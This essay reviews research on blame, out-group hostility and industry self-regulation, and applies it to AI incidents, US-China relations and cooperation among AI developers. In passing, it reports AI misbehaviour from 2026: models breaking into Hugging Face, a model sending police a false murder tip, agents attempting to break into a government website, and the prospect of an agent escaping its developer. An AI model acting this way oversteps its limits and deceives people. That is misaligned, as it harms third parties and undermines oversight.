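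### From blame to punishment

The next step after blaming a rival is wanting to punish it. Bolsen and colleagues randomly assigned 1,071 Americans to read an account of the virus passing naturally from animals to humans, an account of it leaking from a Chinese laboratory, both accounts, or nothing. They then measured belief in a laboratory origin on a seven-point scale. Compared with reading nothing, the natural-origin account caused this belief to fall by 0.33 points and the laboratory account caused it to rise by 0.40.

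People who believed more strongly in a laboratory origin also wanted to penalize China more, by 0.63 points for each extra point of belief. This is only a correlation, since someone who already disliked China would find the laboratory story easier to believe and would also be more willing to penalize it. The published figures combined suggest that reading the laboratory story raised support for penalties by only about a quarter of a point, which is small enough to be chance. The story mentioned both an accidental and a deliberate leak, so the experiment cannot show how much intent matters.

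Lin (2021), in *COVID-19 and American Attitudes toward U.S.-China Disputes*, found a stronger link between blame and hawkish views in a survey of 855 Americans in May 2020. Respondents said which government was responsible for the pandemic's toll in the United States. They also chose how the United States should respond to China's claims in the South China Sea, from fully respecting them to taking military action. The ratio of people who preferred sanctions to people who would respect the claims was 2.2 times as high among those who blamed only China's government as among those who blamed both governments. The same ratio for military action was 2.6 times as high. These comparisons adjust for party, nationalism and general hawkishness.

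A simple desire to punish does not fully explain the pattern. Blaming only China was associated with purely verbal condemnation (2.3 times) about as strongly as with sanctions, and its link to more frequent naval patrols was not significant. The link to higher tariffs was weak after all the adjustments. Lin's data also cannot establish whether the blame or the wish to be tough on China came first.

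People can blame more than one country for the same event. *The soft power cost of COVID-19 in OECD countries* (Thomas, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares opinion in 12 wealthy democracies in the summer of 2020 with the average for the previous three years, and finds that views of both China and the United States became less favorable. The researchers suggest that people held China responsible for letting the virus spread and the United States for handling it badly. Views of China worsened more than views of the United States in most of the countries, but not in Germany, Italy or South Korea. The pandemic affected every country, so the study had no control group, and other events of those years may explain part of the decline.

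For years, fine dust has blown into South Korea from China and mixed with pollution from South Korea's own cars and power plants. The harm is unintended, but Song (2023), in *Air Pollution Coverage, Anti-Chinese Sentiment, and Attitudes Towards Foreign Policy*, found that the share of news items on the problem that blamed China rose from about 36% in 2015 to 75% in 2017. In a 2021 poll, 89% of South Koreans cited air pollution as a reason for disliking China, slightly more than cited COVID-19. However, when Song showed 504 people either an article that blamed China or a neutral one, the article blaming China had no significant overall effect on their opinion of the country. One article may add little when over 94% of the public already thinks China is responsible.

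The South Korean case also shows that blame and cooperation can go together. In 2018, about 270,000 people signed a petition demanding that their government press China over the dust. The two governments responded by agreeing to set up a joint environmental center. The petitioners had wanted something tougher, and had asked why South Korea needed to cooperate at all. But their anger pushed the governments to deal with each other, because neither could clean Seoul's air on its own.

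### One blackout and six explanations

An AI incident may have more candidates for blame than a bombing or a virus. Suppose an AI agent controls part of the electricity grid in the American Midwest. One night in January, it cuts power to several towns, and 20 people die of cold. An American company sold the agent but built it on an openly available model from a Chinese laboratory. The logs show that somebody sent the agent unusual instructions an hour before the blackout.

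| Whom Americans blame | Likely effect on their attitudes toward China | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The American company, for poor testing | Little change | Norway, where the attacker came from the majority |
| The US government, for weak rules | Little change at first, but officials have a reason to point at China | The "Chinese virus" label, which drew more blame to Trump |
| The person who sent the instructions | Little change if the person is American, some hostility if Chinese | Terrorist attacks, after which people also blame the attacker's wider group |
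| The Chinese laboratory, for a flawed model | Somewhat worse, especially if people think the government controls the laboratory | COVID-19 and South Korea's air pollution |
| The Chinese government, for sabotage | Much worse, with support for retaliation | Terrorist attacks with a clear link between the attackers and the group |
| The AI system itself | Uncertain, since there may be no foreign group to resent | None of the cases above |

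These predictions are rough because none of the studies behind them is about AI. The most secure prediction is that sabotage would cause more hostility toward China than a domestic company's mistake would. The difference in hostility between sabotage and a Chinese laboratory's honest error is harder to estimate, because the COVID-19 research did not compare accidents with intentional acts.

None of the six explanations predicts that Americans would feel warmer toward China. In Norway and New Zealand, attitudes improved toward a minority that the attacker hated, and leaders and crowds publicly took its side. China would not be a victim of the blackout, nor would it receive sympathy. At best, a blackout that Americans blame on their own company would leave their opinion of China unchanged.

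Many people would blame two or three of the candidates at once. In Lin's survey, people who blamed both governments were less hawkish than those who blamed only China's. AI incidents often involve several parties, so if this finding holds for AI, shared responsibility could soften the reaction to them. But Bolsen and colleagues cite research finding that people are more likely to protest when they blame one specific target, even if many are to blame. This gives an advantage to politicians who can pin a complicated failure on one foreign culprit.

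People in China could blame the same blackout on the American company for using a sound model recklessly. Thomas and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese attitudes toward the United States also worsened after the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because people in China thought their own country had handled it better. One incident can therefore harden attitudes on both sides, with each public blaming the other country.

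### Before anyone knows the cause

Investigators might need weeks to find out who sent the agent its instructions, and might never be sure. Meanwhile, people would probably choose the explanation that suits their politics. In Lin's survey, 49% of Republicans blamed only China's government for the pandemic's toll in America, compared with 25% of Democrats, while 19% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats blamed only the US government. A Republican was president at the time, so part of this gap may reflect loyalty to him more than any settled view of China.

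The story in Bolsen and colleagues' experiment that gave both accounts of the virus's origin is the closest test here of uncertain attribution. The researchers expected the two accounts to cancel out. Instead, people who read both leaned slightly more toward the laboratory explanation than people who read nothing, by 0.24 points, though this could be chance. They were also more than half a point further from the natural explanation than people who read only that account. Raising the possibility of a foreign culprit was enough to undo the effect of the scientific account. The story ended with the case for a laboratory leak, which may have given that side an advantage.

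But doubt did not make people more punitive. The published figures imply that people who read both accounts were, if anything, slightly less willing to penalize China than people who read nothing. This is only one experiment, and it was about a virus, but it suggests that people can suspect a rival without yet wanting to act against it.

A delay in establishing the cause could weaken resentment or let it harden. After terrorist attacks in Britain, angry language on Twitter fell most of the way back to normal within days, so a finding of sabotage two months after the blackout might reach a much calmer public. Officials who wait for the evidence would then face less pressure to retaliate. But suspicion that forms in the first days may outlast a later finding that the fault was domestic, particularly if politicians have already committed themselves to blaming China. A government that knows it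 is innocent therefore has a strong reason to explain itself within hours. An incident channel would let it do so, though the other side would still have to believe the explanation.

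## Whether rival AI companies are an out-group at all

The studies of attacks and of COVID-19 measured hostility toward nations, religions and ethnic groups. An AI developer is a business, and most people don't work for one. If the public doesn't see OpenAI as an out-group, then after an accident the company could lose customers and face lawsuits without facing anything like the prejudice that follows a terrorist attack.

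### What makes a group easy to resent

In 1958 the psychologist Donald Campbell coined the word "entitativity" for how far people see a collection of individuals as a single unit. Lickel, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *Varieties of Groups and the Perception of Group Entitativity*, asked students in the United States and Poland to rate 40 groups, from families to people queuing at a bank. The more the members seemed to interact, the more the students saw them as a real group. The students rated families and friends as the most group-like, then small working groups, then broad categories such as women.

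These perceptions affect how much people blame a group for its members' actions. *A Case of Collective Responsibility* (Lickel, Schmader and Hamilton, 2003) found that people held the killers' parents and friends more responsible for the 1999 Columbine High School shootings if they saw those groups as tightly knit.

AI companies probably score high on this measure. Each has a name, a famous chief executive and staff who work together every day, so people naturally say that "OpenAI" did something. They score much lower on the other properties that keep a group a target.

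Tajfel and Turner argued that people tend to move to a better group if they believe they can, and are more likely to fight for their own group if the boundary is hard to cross. AI staff can move between rival companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The companies' owners and suppliers also overlap. Google has a stake in Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own. In November 2025, Anthropic also accepted investments from Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, and from Nvidia, which sells chips to both.

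It is also impossible to tell by sight which AI company someone works for, and people who use an AI product often don't know whose model it runs on. The companies have little history with each other, unlike the United States and China, whose soldiers fought each other in Korea. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Elon Musk's xAI in 2023, and the bitterest quarrels have been between individuals, such as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found.

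The biggest difference is that most of the public isn't on either side. A British voter who heard about an attack in London already belonged to the group under attack, whereas someone who reads about an accident at Google has no loyalty to a rival laboratory and may well use products from several laboratories.

Employees and executives may see rival companies as an out-group even if the public does not. The teenagers in Tajfel's experiments favored a group they had belonged to for only a few minutes, so people who have spent years at one laboratory can surely do the same. Tajfel and Turner also expected people to compare themselves most with similar groups, and few organizations are as alike as the leading AI developers. Employees and executives also decide whether to warn a competitor about a dangerous flaw, so their favoritism could harm cooperation between companies more than public feeling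 could. The evidence for such favoritism among AI staff, however, is mostly anecdotal.

### How a company becomes national or foreign

People who would not readily treat a company as an out-group may do so if they see it as part of a country. American executives have encouraged people to see AI companies this way. Werner noted that OpenAI described AI in 2023 as a project for everyone's benefit, while Altman described it a year later as a contest between nations. She also saw a risk for the companies, because a government that accepts AI as a matter of national survival can decide that a particular company is not one of "us". When the US government took over much of American physics during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, it did not want every physicist, and it told many to cooperate or step aside.

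Something close to this happened to Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

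The government had typically used this label for opponents such as China, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief*. Here it applied the label to an American company, Anthropic, but not to two of its American rivals, OpenAI and xAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because it issued two designations under different laws. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on one. Two weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August the California court found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according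 to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In a filing covered by MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), government lawyers answered that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", so losing on one did not affect the other.

On September 25 the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any developer that keeps control of its models after selling access to them, including those that agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse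 (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

This case is good evidence that a government can treat a domestic developer as a threat, but poor evidence that AI incidents cause this, since the trigger was a contract dispute and no system had malfunctioned. It also provides little evidence about public attitudes, because a procurement label can bind the Pentagon's contractors without changing what anyone thinks of Anthropic's employees.

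The label didn't even settle the government's own attitude toward Anthropic. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by September 30, five days after the ruling, Anthropic had joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House safety pact after a meeting with President Trump. It is hard to imagine the government doing this if it had come to see Anthropic as an enemy.

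Chinese developers have more trouble losing their label because it comes from their nationality, which they can't negotiate away. Within weeks of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, Taiwan and Australia banned its products from government devices on security grounds. There is a real reason to treat company and state as one, because a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. A DeepSeek executive who wanted to refuse the government would therefore have less freedom to do so than Anthropic's did. But treating them as one also means that a Chinese laboratory's honest mistake can look like an act of the state.

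Even so, customers often ignore nationality when the product is good. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A change of owner can also make a foreign product domestic. The 2024 American law against TikTok threatened to ban the app only if its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, kept it, so a sale would make the same app acceptable. A sale could not make an ethnic or religious minority acceptable to people who dislike it, which is a good reason to doubt that hostility toward companies works like hostility toward minorities.

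European companies are now also grouping by region. In December 2026, eight of them agreed to work together to "win the AI race", in the words of Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

### Who loses when one company has an accident

If AI companies aren't an out-group in the usual sense, it is more useful for understanding cooperation to ask how an accident at one company affects the others. Its rivals might gain the customers it loses, or the public might lose trust in the whole industry, which would hurt rivals that had no part in the accident.

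Economists have mostly studied this through share prices, and they find that one company's trouble can either hurt or help its competitors. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that when a company announced bankruptcy, its competitors lost about 1% of their value on average. The loss was larger where the companies' share prices had previously moved together, a sign that investors saw them as similar. But in industries with few competitors and little debt, the competitors gained value.

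Air crashes are closer to AI incidents than bankruptcies are. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), Bosch, Eckard and Singal found signs that some passengers switch to another airline after a crash while others fly less. Airlines that shared many routes with the one that crashed did better than those that shared few, presumably because they could pick up its passengers.

In the chemical industry, one company's accident also hurt others. A leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that the shares of 47 other chemical companies fell significantly too, though less for companies that had already published more about their environmental record. This shows that the other companies had a financial interest in Union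 Carbide's safety. It doesn't directly measure public trust, because share prices reflect what investors expect, including the cost of new regulation.

AI has features of both patterns. It has only a handful of leading developers, and many customers can switch between them in an afternoon, which should help the rivals of a company that has an accident. But the developers build similar systems by similar methods, and several of them had accidents in 2026. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents including an Anthropic model that sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and suspected AI agents that tried to break into a Canadian government website. A competitor that has admitted to an accident of its own can't easily present itself as the safe choice.

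People's beliefs about the cause probably matter too. Ortutay notes that some critics blame the episodes on poor security at the companies, while others worry that AI agents could start pursuing their own agenda. Rivals can profit from one company's carelessness, but a fault in the technology is a problem for all of them.

### Two industries that tried to police themselves

After the reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear operators quickly decided that they had the same problem. By December, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The operators believed that a serious accident at the worst plant in the country could close all the others, a view reflected in the title of the sociologist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

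INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators, then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the heads of badly run plants have to sit among their peers. It also had outside help from insurers, which took its grades into account, and from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down.

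INPO needed that help. Rees describes how INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, harshly criticizing its managers, and the top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the 1980s. INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, probably deserves some of the credit, though the government also tightened its rules in those years. Unlike AI companies, most reactor operators were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could teach one in Georgia how to avoid an accident without helping a competitor.

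The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with a voluntary code called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in 1988. Members had to commit to it, but in its early years they assessed their own progress, with no outside inspectors and no real penalty for falling behind. A company could therefore gain a good reputation from joining without doing the work. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the emissions of members and non-members and found that members were cleaning up more slowly. They concluded that industries have difficulty regulating themselves without explicit sanctions.

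Later research with better methods found even worse results on pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that taking part cut accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or nearly 70%. One possible reason is that an explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, whereas slightly higher emissions mostly go unnoticed. If so, a voluntary AI code might do more to prevent spectacular incidents than to reduce slow or hidden risks.

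The code may also have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this spillover shrank after Responsible Care began. This protection also has a drawback for safety, because companies that are hurt less by each other's accidents have less reason to watch each other.

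### What AI companies have done together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a joint safety body, in July 2023, before the AI industry had had a disaster. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Fierce competitors were therefore already cooperating on the less demanding forms of safety work. However, the Forum doesn't grade its members as INPO grades nuclear plants, and it isn't backed by a regulator that could close a laboratory.

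The incidents of 2026 led to more joint activity, although that activity at first split the industry. In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Nvidia launched an Open Secure AI Alliance without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, raised the possibility that the alliance was a response to the break-in. This looks like the start of a split between companies that publish their models and companies that keep them private.

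The three companies that Nvidia left out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then began planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, amid rising public fear about AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

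An article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, added detail to that reporting. The Authority would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting accidents and accredit independent auditors. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. 李 reports that the Hugging Face break-in added to the urgency.

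Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority is modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry and is itself supervised by a federal agency. An AI body that companies can decline to join would have FINRA's structure but not its power, and would be closer to Responsible Care. The planned authority's accredited auditors would be an improvement on early Responsible Care if companies have to act on what the auditors find.

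Such a body might also favor its founders. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the rules could keep competitors out. If rivals think a safety standard is being used against them, it might deepen the division it was meant to reduce.

Governments have brought some of the same companies together again. On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI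 safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the same safety promise four months after one company's models broke into the other's systems. This suggests that the break-in did not make them lasting enemies, although signing required little of them.

The signers of the Paris Call agreed to publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive, and developers committed to being able to shut down their models. The text is vaguer about warnings. The signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between AI companies, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which falls well short of setting up an incident channel. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on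 risk and that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

On December 4 came news of another agreement, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names five of the companies that signed. Comparing the three agreements shows which developers are willing to sign alongside each other:

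| Developer | White House pact (September) | Paris Call (November) | Dumfries House Principles (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google, Nvidia | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Meta, xAI | Signed | Did not sign | Not among those named |
| Hugging Face, Mistral AI | Did not sign | Signed | Not among those named |
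| Chinese developers | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not among those named |

The split into two camps in July did not last. Nvidia signed the White House pact with all three companies it had left out of its alliance, and later joined them again in the Dumfries House Principles. American developers that compete for the same customers and staff have made promises together, at least when the promises were mild and a head of state asked for them.

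No Chinese developer is a named signer of any of the three. This fits the idea that the boundary that matters is between countries, but hostility may not be the reason. The White House pact was a domestic arrangement, and the foundation that drafted the Dumfries House Principles works on relations between Britain and the United States, so the organizers may never have asked a Chinese company. When governments did include Chinese developers, at least one, Zhipu AI, signed the safety commitments from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

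## When the machine itself is the out-group

Nationality matters less if people come to see AI systems themselves as the outsiders. An American and a Chinese engineer are both human, so they have more in common with each other than with an AI system, whoever built it. Ronald Reagan made a similar argument at the United Nations in 1987, when he suggested that countries would quickly forget their differences if they faced an alien threat from another world.

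### From "us and them" to "we"

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio explain how this could work with their common in-group identity model. Everyone belongs to nested groups, such as a city, a country and the human species. If something draws attention to a larger group, people start to see former outsiders as part of a wider "us", or shared identity, and favor them as they already favor their own side. People stay as biased as before, but the bias now benefits more of humanity.

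Jeboda and colleagues note that people may refuse to give up a group identity they value for a larger one. A dual identity, in which people keep the old identity and add the larger one, can then work better. Few Americans or Chinese would stop identifying with their country because of an AI accident, so a dual identity is the most anyone could realistically expect.

The best-known evidence that hostile groups can make peace comes from a summer camp. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) describe dividing 22 boys at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. The groups competed for prizes and were soon trading insults and raiding each other's cabins. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that the boys came to avoid each other even during pleasant activities. The researchers then created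 problems that neither group could solve alone. The boys worked together to start a truck and, according to JoVE's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, pooled their money to see the film *Treasure Island*. After several such tasks, the hostility subsided.

The study has serious flaws. It involved only 22 boys from similar backgrounds and had no comparison camp where the groups fought but had no shared tasks. The camp staff were researchers who wanted a conflict to study. *The Lost Boys* (2018), by the psychologist Gina Perry, describes a failed attempt the year before, in which the boys had made friends before the researchers split them up. When the staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings, hoping that each group would blame the other, the boys worked out that the adults were responsible.

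Even taken at face value, Robbers Cave is better evidence for shared goals than for a shared enemy, since the truck was a problem the boys could work on together without hating anyone. Sherif had tried a common enemy at a 1949 camp, where boys from both groups played together against an outside team. He later objected that this method only replaces a small conflict with a larger one. That objection is weaker if the enemy is a machine, because uniting against it need not turn people against other humans.

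### Six studies of robots at work

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) is the most direct test of whether machines can unite people. Its six studies in effect tested whether thinking about robot workers makes people more accepting of immigrants and of people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. The paper reports 3,312 participants in total, although the final samples it lists add up to 3,022.

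| Study | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (181 people) | Reported their anxiety about robots and their attitudes to human out-groups | People more anxious about robots were less prejudiced (r from −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 (323) | Read that robots were taking human jobs, or that robots were a fad | The first article led to less anxiety about out-groups and fewer objections to them as neighbors (d = 0.22 for each) |
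| 3 (599) | Rated out-groups as in-laws, bosses, politicians, doctors and military commanders; half also rated a humanoid robot | Those who rated a robot scored the human out-groups 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
| 4 (729) | Awarded bonuses, $100 each if divided equally, to workers in an imaginary community; for half, some workers were robots | Black workers got $4.67 less than White workers without robots, and $1.29 less with them |
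| 5 (583) | Wrote about the robot workforce, a time they felt anxious, or breakfast | Those who wrote about robots identified with one more human group out of 12, but were no less prejudiced overall |
| 6 (607) | Read about robots marrying people, taking jobs and running for office, or a neutral text | Those who read about robots felt closer to humanity and rated out-groups 5.2 points higher out of 100 |

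Across the six studies, prejudice was lower by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (d). The average rise in hostility after terrorism is about as large. Jackson and colleagues attribute the reduction in prejudice to "panhumanism", a feeling of closeness to all other humans. In Study 6, the effect was similar for White, Black and Hispanic participants.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. In Study 3, a person who had just imagined a robot as a son-in-law might give a higher score to any human, without feeling closer to humanity. The text in Study 6 asked people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which strongly hinted at the hypothesis. Study 2 had no neutral article, and both of its significant results barely reached statistical significance.

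Study 4 is harder to dismiss because people divided a budget instead of describing their feelings, and because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. But the money was imaginary, and the smaller gap between White and Asian workers did not shrink significantly.

All the out-groups in these studies were also people whom participants could easily meet in their own country. No study covered a rival government or its citizens, so 0.26 is probably too optimistic for relations between the United States and China.

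Later research from China gives some support. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, surveyed 806 Chinese adults and found that those with more experience of AI identified more with humankind, relative to how much they identified with other Chinese people. The link held in a second survey of 981 people after adjusting for how threatening they found AI. But this is a correlation, and people with a global outlook may simply be keener to try new technology.

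### When automation makes people more hostile

Other research, including some by Jackson and colleagues, links automation to greater prejudice. In their data from 37 countries, prejudice increased more over 42 years in the countries that automated fastest, and rising unemployment explained part of the difference. The participants in their experiments had only thought about robots, while many people in those countries had lost jobs.

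*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with a total of 31,581 participants. People who worried more about automation thought worse of immigrants, in American and European data going back to 1986. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes the final study, in which participants chose whom a company should lay off to cut costs. They chose to lay off a larger share of the immigrants when the reason was new technology than when it was ordinary restructuring.

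Jackson and colleagues suggest two conditions that might explain the contradiction. The first is how people picture the machine. A humanoid robot in a factory can look like a member of another group, which makes humans seem alike, whereas a self-checkout counter looks like an economic change and leaves people competing for the remaining jobs. The second is whether people know that machines are responsible for job losses. According to the University of Alberta's *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (2020), politicians often blame immigrants for unemployment that automation caused.

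The evidence for the second condition is weak. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports on three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, who told people that automation was a much greater risk to jobs than immigration or trade. This did not change their views on immigration or trade. Similarly, a government report that traces an accident to a software fault may do little to change the minds of people who already blame a foreign rival.

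The strongest challenge comes from the eight studies in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024). In one, 400 people in China read a news article, adapted from Jackson and colleagues' second study, that described robots either as taking human jobs or as a passing fad. Each participant then named someone from their in-group or their out-group and said how willing they would be to help that person. The article about robots taking jobs reduced willingness to help an out-group member by about 0.3 standard deviations and had no effect on willingness to help an in-group member. In another study, students wrote letters of encouragement to poor children. Those who had first written about the threats from robots wrote letters about 40% shorter than the other students' letters.

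Xu and colleagues argue that merely noticing robots can unite people, whereas feeling threatened by them leads people to look for scapegoats, especially when they believe resources are scarce. However, the American article was also about robots taking jobs, so the degree of threat may not explain the different results. The studies also differed in whether they measured attitudes toward a whole category of people or help for one particular outsider, and their participants lived in different countries. None of these later studies exactly replicates the American ones, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

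If scarcity is the reason, cooperation on AI will be harder, because a lead over a rival is scarce by definition. A frightening incident that makes officials think more about losing their lead could push the two countries apart even if everyone agrees that the machine is dangerous.

### From a robot at work to an AI that does harm

A robot in an experiment usually has no manufacturer or nationality, but an AI system that causes a real accident has both. After the hypothetical blackout in the Midwest, for example, people could blame an American company or a Chinese laboratory.

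People sometimes blame the machine. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* reviews research in which people held AI systems more responsible for harm than human agents, and used AI as a scapegoat for immoral behavior. After an accident, a government could blame the software, which would let a rival save face. But the company responsible could use the same excuse to avoid fixing anything. The Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* raises this worry about workplace robots, because employees are harder to hold accountable if people blame the robots for errors.

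People also probably don't see machines as a rival group in the way they see other people. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) describes research with almost 2,000 people in North America and Europe. When participants imagined other people losing their jobs, 67% preferred that humans rather than robots replace them, but only 40% preferred a human replacement when they imagined losing their own job. Further studies found that being replaced by a robot threatened people's identity less. This fits Tajfel and Turner's view that people compare themselves mostly with similar groups, and suggests that a robot's success hurts people's pride less than a human rival's does.

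AI systems that talk and plan are more like people than factory robots are, so they may make a more convincing out-group. Wang and Peng expect AI to count as one only if it seems humanlike and close to human ability. But Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024) found in five studies that machines that seem to have feelings can also lead people to treat humans as less human. In the first study, described in PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, 195 people watched a robot either dance or do parkour, then judged plans to treat employees worse, such as replacing their hot meals with shakes. Those who had seen it dance were more willing to accept the plans.

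An incident is therefore most likely to make people see machines as the out-group if the system acts on its own, does something its makers clearly didn't want, and could have come from any advanced laboratory. An agent that escapes from its developer's computers fits this description better than a model that gives bad medical advice. Even then, people may turn against the developers, much as the boys in the failed camp saw through the adults. That could unite the American and Chinese publics against the AI industry, but it would do little to build trust between American and Chinese companies.

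### Shared identity and shared interest

Even if an incident made Americans and Chinese people identify more as humans and feel less divided, they might not support a treaty. Someone who cares about all of humanity can still conclude that it will be safest if democracies build advanced AI first. Jeboda and colleagues describe a related problem, in which members of one group treat their own traits as the standard for the larger group and look down on those who differ. Americans could think of "human values" as American values and see China as a danger to them, and Chinese people could do the same in reverse.

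Something like this happened when researchers tried to unite Americans against a foreign threat. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats. One group read about Russia, Iran and China conspiring against the United States, another about Fourth of July celebrations, and a third about ancient drawings. Everyone then guessed what share of recent immigrants had been to college, with extra pay for accuracy. They saw a guess from a bot posing as a member of the other party before revising their own.

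Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved less toward the supposed Democrat's guess than those who had read about the drawings. They identified more strongly as American, but no more with Democrats. The article had no significant effect on how far Democrats moved. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani partway through the study, Republicans became still less willing to learn from Democrats, though other news in those weeks may have contributed. The experiment showed that a shared identity can grow stronger without including the other side.

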